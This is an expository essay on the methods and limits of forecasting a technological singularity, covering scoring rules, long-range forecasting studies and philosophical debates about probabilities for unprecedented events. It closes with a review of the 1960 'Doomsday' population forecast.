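The Brier score works less well for rare catastrophes. If one happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and a person who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.998, almost the same, although the second thought it ten times less likely. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend that such risks be scored logarithmically, with a score equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two people would then score 4.6 and 6.9.

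A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration compares the probabilities given with how often the events happen. Even ten forecasts are weak evidence. If events that a forecaster rates 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, at least eight out of ten will still happen about one time in six. Low probabilities take far more forecasts to test, since even among 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen.

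The first superintelligence can arrive only once, and philosophers disagree about whether it is legitimate to assign a probability to such an event. But the people who forecast it also forecast other things, and we can check whether the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. We also trust weather forecasters because of their track records, even though each day happens only once, and this is reasonable because tomorrow's weather will probably work much as past weather did.

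### Does skill carry over?

Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within about two years. To test longer horizons, Tetlock and colleagues returned to predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The participants estimated how likely various states were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated how likely various borders were to change. By 2022 the researchers could score all these forecasts.

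Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, reports discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proliferation specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, whereas scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists had on average given Pakistan a 71% chance, North Korea 72% and Taiwan 1%, but they had given Iran 52%.

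The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that skill at long-range forecasting depends on how regular the causes are. A state needs certain means and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

This is some evidence, though not much, that some people can forecast accurately 25 years ahead, because the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving questions and only three states on the list declared themselves nuclear powers. If Treisman is right, the result is more encouraging for forecasts of the approach to a singularity, such as how much computing power companies will build, than for forecasts of its aftermath. Nobody has yet had a chance to learn what regularities a world with superintelligence would have.

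Another study directly compares short-run accuracy with views about the far future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve, although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. General forecasting skill was therefore about as useful as specialist knowledge on these questions.

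The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. We therefore can't settle the disagreement by siding with the more accurate forecasters, since they disagree about as much as everyone else does. The finding does not prove that short-run skill is useless over the long run, because nobody knows yet which long-run beliefs are right.

### Bringing the test forward

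Forecasters can make claims about the aftermath of a singularity more testable by making them conditional, such as "If a superintelligence exists by 2040, there is a 30% chance that a specified event will follow within five years." The forecaster doesn't have to know whether the condition will hold. But nobody can score the forecast if it doesn't, so people risk little by making bold claims that depend on conditions they never expect to be met.

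Conditional forecasts also mislead anyone who reads them as advice. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates in a pandemic. A forecaster might be sure that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, someone who thinks a halt to AI development would make people safer might give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments agree to one, since governments would probably agree only after something had gone badly wrong.

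Another approach is to look for early indicators. In 1993 Vinge listed "symptoms" of an approaching singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He thought that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would begin to improve more slowly in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work.

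In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge added more symptoms of an approaching singularity. The best research organisations would no longer have a crippling shortage of skilled people, and unemployment would persist instead of giving way to jobs in new sectors. He also described an alternative future governed by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which each tenfold increase in hardware power adds only the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software. Large software projects would keep failing, and programming would remain deterministic engineering. On the way to a singularity, by contrast, programmers would turn to biological methods whose results are not fully predictable, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals.

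That last guess looks quite good, since today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks. But a symptom is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely if the singularity is coming than if it isn't. Suppose you give the singularity a 20% chance, and a symptom is 90% likely if it is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Seeing the symptom multiplies the odds by 90/60, from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which raises the probability to only about 27%. Vinge saw this problem with software disasters, which he expected to some extent whether or not the singularity was coming.

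He also set no thresholds, so people can disagree about whether unemployment has become persistent enough to count. The symptoms he listed are evidence about whether a singularity is coming, but they are little help in predicting what it would do.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to choose indicators more systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then named earlier events that would change their estimate. A conditional tree links these events and the changes they would make to the estimate.

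The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most with exact terms. One concerns AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life. It resolves as true if, by 2030, such systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in some country from taking part in a national election, or meet a similar threshold for frozen assets, movement, internet access, housing or jobs.

The researchers then ranked questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer should change someone's belief on average. Suppose you give extinction a 10% chance. An early event is 40% likely, and you would raise your estimate to 19% if it happened and lower it to 4% if it didn't. These numbers are coherent, because 0.4 × 19% + 0.6 × 4% = 10%. On average, the answer will move your estimate by 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 percentage points. Asking about an event that would raise your estimate to 60% but is only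 1% likely is worth much less, because the answer will move your estimate by only about one point on average.

In ratings by a small group of superforecasters, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI from forecasting websites. But the answer to even the best new question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Concerned experts and superforecasters also valued different evidence. The experts' favourite question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that had general abilities and passed tests of alignment, meaning that it does what people intend. On average, the answer would remove nearly 15% of the experts' uncertainty, but less than 0.5% of the superforecasters'.

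A deeper weakness of the method is that it measures what people expect to find convincing. They may be wrong about how they will react, and may react to the wrong things. Many of the forecasters also struggled at first to give coherent answers, implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the outcomes start to become known in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would.

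### Predicting other people's predictions

Reciprocal scoring can be used for questions whose answers can't be checked for a century, or ever. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

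Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast accurately when they are rewarded for matching other forecasters. They had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. Some participants competed for a prize for accuracy, some competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. But the superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, which tied their forecasts to real outcomes, and that tie is missing when two panels only predict each other.

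A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be badly wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States, with each team trying to match the other's predictions. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters also predicted total deaths for the year, which people could later check. Their median was 280,000, but the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September.

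Reciprocal scoring can fail in other ways. Forecasters might all choose an obvious round number to save effort, or friends on opposite teams might share their answers. Someone with private information has a reason to leave it out if the other team is unlikely to have it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless propose the method for long-range scenarios that nobody can score in the ordinary way. It could reveal what careful people believe about the aftermath of a singularity, but if they all share a blind spot, they will get better scores by keeping it than by correcting it.

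### Five statements about the aftermath

All five statements below have a meaning, but only the last is a forecast.

| Statement | Does it rule anything out? | Can people check it in time? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the singularity, everything will be different." | Almost nothing | No | Any outcome that would clearly count against it |
| "Superintelligent machines will have feelings that no human can ever detect." | Yes | No | Any evidence that people could obtain, and a confidence |
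| "Superintelligence will eventually make people much richer." | Very little, because there is no deadline | Only if it comes true | A date, a measure of wealth and a confidence |
| "Ten years after the first superintelligence, world output will be ten times larger." | Yes | Perhaps | An agreed test for the first superintelligence, and a confidence |
| "If a named panel rules by the end of 2040 that an AI system beats the best human specialists at nearly every task on a published list, there is a 30% chance that annual world electricity generation will at least double within five years, on the International Energy Agency's figures." | Yes, though only weakly, because it gives a probability | Yes, if the panel makes that ruling | A record that shows what this person's 30% is worth |

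The claim about undetectable feelings is either true or false, and the answer might matter a great deal morally, but the claim is speculation because people could never find out. The claim about getting richer is closer to a forecast, since its author could easily make it one by adding a deadline, a measure and a number.

The electricity forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.09 if generation did not double and 0.49 if it did, but neither result would show whether 30% was the right probability. To judge that, we would need many other forecasts by the same person. The forecast also needs a rule for how to resolve it if the agency stops publishing figures. Making the claim easy to check has also made it less relevant to what most people want to know, since electricity generation could double whether people are thriving or extinct.

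## Can a probability mean anything for an event without precedent?

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that electricity generation will double within five years of the first superintelligence has no past cases from which to calculate that figure. Some economists have concluded that such numbers measure nothing. The opposing view comes from the Bayesian tradition in statistics, which treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. People can have beliefs about events that have never happened, so on this view they can also assign probabilities to those events.

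### "We simply do not know"

The sceptics take much of their vocabulary from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die, but we have to find the chance that a building will burn down by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to count and can only make an estimate. Knight called the first two kinds "risk" and the third "uncertainty". Champagne makers know roughly what proportion of their bottles will burst, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost, but they can't do the same with the chance that they have misjudged the market.

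Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct, but he maintained that business people do estimate how likely they are to be right, and that these estimates strongly affect what they do. He therefore did not rule out putting a number on uncertainty, though he is sometimes cited as if he had. He also held that when there is only a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He thought such isolated cases were rare, and gave the example of a decision on which somebody stakes a whole fortune or their life. The first superintelligence might well be another. Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty matters most to insurers, who can pool the risks of thousands of fires but cannot do the same for singularities.

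Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about some matters, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970: "We simply do not know." He added that we have to act anyway, so we behave as if we had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results.

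We can be less ignorant than Keynes claimed and still be unable to calculate a probability. In February 1937 nobody could calculate the chance of a European war, but people had good reasons to think war more likely than it had been ten years earlier, and it began in September 1939. Keynes could have accepted this, because he had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value, though we can still rank some of them.

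The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Radical uncertainty is uncertainty for which no agreed probabilities exist. Kay and King want people who face it to ask "What is going on here?", find the story that best explains their situation, and keep testing it against other stories. One of their examples is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. His advisers gave probabilities from below 50% to 95% that bin Laden was there. Obama complained that such probabilities disguised the uncertainty, and Kay and King agree with him.

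The example seems to me to support a weaker conclusion than theirs.

Because the advisers gave numbers, Obama could at least see how far they disagreed, which the word "probably" would have hidden. Bhidé also argues in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that missing information creates disagreements and that imaginative storytelling helps people resolve them. But adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, even though each one makes the story less likely to be true.

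### Belief as a betting price

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, proposed in *Truth and Probability* (1926) measuring a belief by the bets a person would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that he required a person's degrees of belief to fit together but did not require events to be repeated. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices follow certain consistency rules act as if they assigned one probability to each event and chose the option with the best average result.

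The betting argument for this view runs as follows:

1. If your credence in a statement is 0.3, you consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. You would buy or sell the ticket at that price.
2. Suppose your credences break the rules of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, you give 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial.
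3. A bookmaker sells you both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one of them pays out, so you lose two cents whatever happens.
4. Any other violation of the rules also lets a bookmaker construct a set of bets that you are certain to lose, known as a Dutch book.
5. If your credences obey the rules, no finite set of bets at your prices can guarantee you a loss.
6. Your credences should therefore obey the rules of probability.

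None of these steps relies on past cases, so the argument applies to a singularity as much as to a horse race. But it has gaps, several of which Vineberg sets out in the encyclopedia's main entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*. You can refuse to bet, a careless bookmaker might take the wrong side and hand you a certain profit, and your betting prices may differ from your beliefs. Ramsey and de Finetti both thought the underlying fault was a kind of inconsistency, and that the lost money only made it visible.

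Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which credence a person should have. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and someone who gives it a 99.9% chance can both be consistent.

Bets on extinction have a further problem, which is that nobody could collect the winnings. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is sure it will. One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If we ignore interest, those terms favour Yudkowsky only if he thinks the world has less than a 50% chance of surviving. But people also borrow because they want money now, so the terms of such a bet reflect both beliefs and impatience.

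The first step also assumes that you have a single price at which you would both buy and sell. You might instead pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket and refuse to sell one for less than 40.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but whichever they choose, they prefer to draw from the first urn.

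No single set of probabilities can explain those choices. If you would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black, you must think each color less than 50% likely in the second urn. Your two probabilities for that urn then add up to less than 100%, although every ball in it is red or black. Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage, stuck to such choices after thinking about the conflict with Savage's rules.

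The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that you can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes your chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the mixture. If 80 of the 100 balls are red, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This is a good reason not to avoid the second urn, but it helps less with a singularity, because people can't toss a coin to choose whether they gain from survival or from extinction.

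The blogger Scott Alexander defends single probabilities in a different way. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unfamiliar process with two groups of outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Alexander gives heads a 50% chance in all three cases. He argues that the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

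Two people can give the same probability for an event and have good reason to react very differently to new evidence, because they started with different evidence. Suppose you begin by thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Ten heads in a row would raise your probability of another head from 1/2 to 11/12, or about 92%. If you know that the coin is fair, your probability stays at 1/2. A forecast about the aftermath of a singularity is more like the first case, so anyone who relies on it should expect to revise it.

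### A range instead of a number

Some theorists think that people who avoid Ellsberg's second urn are reasonable, and that a single number misrepresents what they believe. These theorists instead use an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 1% to 30%. We can picture it as a committee whose members each have a precise probability. The person is sure that one statement is more likely than another only if every member agrees.

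A range of probabilities can also explain the gap between buying and selling prices. If your credence in a statement runs from 10% to 40%, you would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and at most 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Buying both would cost at most 70 cents and return $1, so a bookmaker can't exploit you in the usual way.

Ranges are harder to act on than single probabilities. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is above 5%. A range of 1% to 30% doesn't settle whether to take it, because the range includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold. A further decision rule, such as always preparing for the worst case in the range, can settle the choice.

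The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated the difficulty in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with two bets, offered to you one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. If you take both, you gain $5 either way.

If your credence in the statement is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. At least one of these is always positive, so a person with a precise credence who cares only about the money will never refuse both. But if your credence runs from 10% to 80%, the value of bet A runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and the value of bet B from −$7.50 up to $10. It then seems permissible to refuse each bet, even though taking both guarantees $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that you should consider the two offers together. That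 works if you know both are coming, but governments seldom know which choices they will face next.

Widening the range to allow for ignorance can also stop a person from learning. Suppose you start with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, then see evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is true. A starting probability of 10% rises to 25%, and one of 50% rises to 75%. But others started so close to 0 that they are still close to it, so the full range is still everything between 0 and 1. To learn anything, you have to start with a narrower range, and its ends may be as hard to justify as a single number.

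### It depends how you write the list

The principle of indifference gives every outcome on a list the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. If the list is "humanity dies out" and "humanity survives", extinction gets 1/2. If we split survival into a future that people control and one that machines control, extinction gets 1/3. If we list 99 kinds of survival, it gets 1/100. If we list 99 kinds of extinction and one kind of survival, it gets 99/100.

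The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose we know only that the change from human-level AI to superintelligence will take between one and ten years. If every duration is equally likely, there is about an 11% chance that it will take less than two years. But we could instead describe the change by its speed, the fraction completed per year, which lies between 0.1 and 1. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it will take less than two years is about 56%.

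Alexander relies on something like this principle when he writes that a person with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024) objects strongly to his use of 50%, although it says it is not defending the rival view of probability as frequency. The betting argument shows why 50% fails as a general rule. At most one of these three claims can be true: AI will destroy the world, AI will make everybody rich, and AI will change very little. Somebody who gave each of them 50% would pay $1.50 for three tickets that could return no more than $1 in total.

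In Alexander's unfamiliar process, somebody has assigned the labels arbitrarily and you have no idea which is which, but nobody has shuffled the labels "extinction" and "survival". Knight made a similar point about coins when he argued that we know there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely being unaware of one. In any case, Alexander doesn't think that anyone has zero knowledge about AI. He points out that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a probability of extinction much lower than 50%.

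That is an appeal to a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate for a new one. Knight had noticed that we can always find such a class if we are loose enough about what counts as similar. The trouble is that there are too many of them:

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has wiped out humanity | Very unlikely |
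| Mammal species over a typical century before humans | Roughly one in 10,000 died out | Very unlikely |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | All have disappeared since our own species spread | Very likely |

The first row is also biased, because nobody would be left to count a technology that had wiped out humanity. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend in deaths from AI, if we could establish one, would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

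These conflicts at least show that the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence is more like a tool or a rival. People who think of it as a tool will compare it with earlier technologies, while people who think of it as a rival will compare it with our own species. They cannot determine which comparison is right by counting past cases.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these methods divide belief among outcomes that somebody has already thought of. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible outcomes at all. Knight mentioned it almost as an afterthought, writing of events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Savage knew that his theory needed a complete list of possibilities, and he meant the theory for "small worlds" where a person can write one. He thought it ridiculous to try to plan even a picnic by considering everything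 that might happen.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines somebody 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They might consider every science they knew and every future one they could imagine, and still never think of computer science.

The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, an extra entry on the list for "something else". It lets the probabilities add up to 1, but it makes them hard to update. Suppose you give theory A 50%, theory B 30% and the catch-all 20%, then observe something that had a 50% chance under A and a 10% chance under B. To update the probability of A, you also need to know how likely the observation was under "something else", which you can't know without knowing what the something else is. A rises to 89% if the observation was impossible under the catch-all, but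 only to 52% if it was certain.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of those you already knew about. In their example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. A friend then suggests that they may be planning you a surprise party. Once you have thought of the party, an affair seems less likely compared with an ordinary warm friendship, although you had considered both from the start.

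In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people can learn where to expect surprises. A chemist who enters a new field may have no idea what will turn up, but can reasonably expect more surprises than in a field studied for a century. Forecasters can likewise have good reason to expect that they have missed something about the aftermath of a singularity. This is a reason to give the catch-all a large share of the probability, though it doesn't show what belongs in it.

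Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2025 series of essays on unawareness. People who want to do what is best for everyone, over the whole of the future, may cause enormous consequences that they have never thought of, or have thought of only in outline. DiGiovanni argues that they should therefore use ranges for the value of their actions, and that these ranges are often too wide to show which action is better. He rejects the reply that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. Like the principle of indifference, that reply treats not knowing the balance as a reason to think it is even.

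Unawareness is less of a problem for narrower questions. People will either be alive in 2100 or not, and those two outcomes cover nearly every possibility, including ones the forecaster hasn't thought of. Ngo points out that even this question could turn out to be badly framed, for instance if people have by then merged with machines or exist only in digital form. But most unforeseen possibilities still fall under one of the two outcomes, and the forecaster has to decide how to divide them.

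People disagree about whether the probability they report should account for flaws and gaps in their model that they can't identify. Ngo describes two norms for discussing unprecedented events. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for those unidentified flaws and gaps. Suppose one person says there is a 90% chance of AI catastrophe, meaning that their model contains very few routes to survival. A listener who follows Knightian norms takes this as a claim to predict the future with extraordinary accuracy, and the two end up arguing about that instead of about AI. Ngo thinks this happened in his own debates with Yudkowsky.

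Ngo suggests that the clearest report would give three percentages, such as 60% for catastrophe, 15% against and 25% for Knightian uncertainty. This is close to having a catch-all, and it implies a range of 60% to 85% for catastrophe. In practice, Ngo writes, people tend to add the third percentage to the side that doesn't have the burden of proof, which turns this report into a plain 60% for catastrophe. He admits the practice is unprincipled. It also treats the unknown possibilities as safe, and a commenter on his post objected that doubts about your model are reassuring only if you had some other reason to expect a good outcome.

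### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The best-known recent attack on probabilities of extinction, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), objects to governments using them, but doesn't claim that they are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, deducing it from a theory or relying on judgement.

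They accept that deduction works for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases. Astronomers can extend that relationship to large impacts. A lack of precedent is therefore not enough to make a probability unreliable. On this account, forecasters of AI lack a tested theory that connects the cases we have seen to the unprecedented one.

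Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the participants' explanations and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

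Alexander answers that we have good reason to trust some people's probabilities. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Because the team's forecasts are well calibrated, an oil trader who used them would do better than one who guessed. Alexander accepts that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express an opinion. If a team of experts thinks a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely, a space agency will want to know whether they mean 5% or 25%.

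Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections would not make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that we can't use a forecaster's record to detect exaggeration of tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by logarithmic score, and around a trillion by Brier score.

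The calculation depends on that even spread. If we tested the forecasters only on very unlikely events, we would find the difference much sooner. For 1,000 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, the cautious forecaster would expect about ten to happen, and almost certainly none would. If the true chance of each were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 23,000. So we can, in principle, detect when a forecaster exaggerates small risks. The first objection is harder to answer, because the events in such a test would still be very unlike extinction.

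They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. But suppose you think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The best answer under either score is the average, about 5%, because that is the overall chance the two possibilities imply, though it may look like an exaggeration if you think in orders of magnitude.

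Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus and so has an interest in the matter, replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI progress, and that these probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. Accountability is an advantage over vague warnings, but it requires knowing the outcome, and for extinction the outcome will not be known in time to help.

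How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, a researcher who works on models of AI risk proposed first asking how high the probability would have to be to change what we do. Suppose mandatory safety tests are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and strict limits on AI development only if it is above 1%. The median expert and the median superforecaster would then agree about the tests, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight, but disagree about the limits.

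Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid probability estimates and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, though they left the argument for that to a later essay. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, which is their stated reason for not discussing why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But that political principle is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it gives no grounds for predicting what restrictions would do.

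## How have forecasts of singularities and of AI progress turned out?

Estimates that rest on judgement are easier to trust if similar estimates have come true. The record is short, but it includes one forecast of a singularity with an exact date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population that autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to the UN data that DeGeurin cites in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

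### A doomsday that came due

Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, started from the usual rule that a population N grows in proportion to its size, dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, the population doubles at regular intervals and is finite on every date. Among bacteria in a dish, a falls as N rises, because the bacteria compete for food. Von Foerster's group proposed that a rises with N among humans, because people can communicate and so join forces against nature.

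In the simplest version, a is proportional to N, and the population then reaches infinity on a definite date:

1. If a = cN, where c is a constant, then dN/dt = cN².
2. The rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −c.
3. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and it must reach zero on some particular date.
4. As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without limit.
5. If T is the number of years left until that date, then 1/N = cT, so N = K/T, where K is 1/c.

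The three authors let the data decide the exact power of T. From 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, they obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / T^0.99,

where T counts the years left until 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. Under this formula each doubling takes about half the time that remains. With 60 years to go, the population doubles in 30 years, then in 15, then in seven and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years.

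For the start of 1960, T is 66.87 and T^0.99 is about 64.1. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people.

| Year | T | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 | 7.9 |

The formula still matched world population well after thirty years. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern dates the start of its failure to about 1993. But its growth rate was wrong long before then. The formula implies yearly growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted doomsday, which gives 2.7% for 1990. Actual growth that year was below 2% and had been falling since the 1960s.

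Few people would have noticed this from the totals. The world reached 4 billion people in 1974 (Hart 2026, *News just in*), while the formula gave only about 3.5 billion for that year. Because the real population was ahead of the formula, slower growth at first brought the two closer together, so the formula's totals became more accurate even as the growth pattern it assumed was breaking down.

The paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin measures how closely the data fix the date if the growth law continues to hold, and leaves out the chance that it won't. Moving doomsday to the late end of the margin, in 2032, and keeping the rest of the formula unchanged would still overestimate the 2020 population, at about 15 billion.

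Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that the exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, similarly writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a past pattern will continue, and to persuade people to do something about population growth.

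The paper's subtitle also made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a news report on the paper, said this required no nuclear war or similar disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. They calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

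That is roughly what happened. Hart reports that the average number of births per woman has fallen from five to 2.2, and yearly births per thousand people from 32 to 16. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the equation left out.

Strictly speaking, the "if" statement was never refuted, because its condition failed. But the paper also stated that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that there was considerable confidence that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Readers who took these statements literally had a meaningful but wrong forecast, with numbers for every year until doomsday.

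The infinity came from the equation. Run backwards, the same formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, as the paper noted. The infinity did support one sound prediction, that the growth law had to fail before the end of 2026, because the Earth can't hold infinitely many people. It didn't show whether famine, crowding or smaller families would end that growth. We could likewise infer from a singularity in a model of technological progress that the model will stop working by a certain date, but we could infer little about what comes next.

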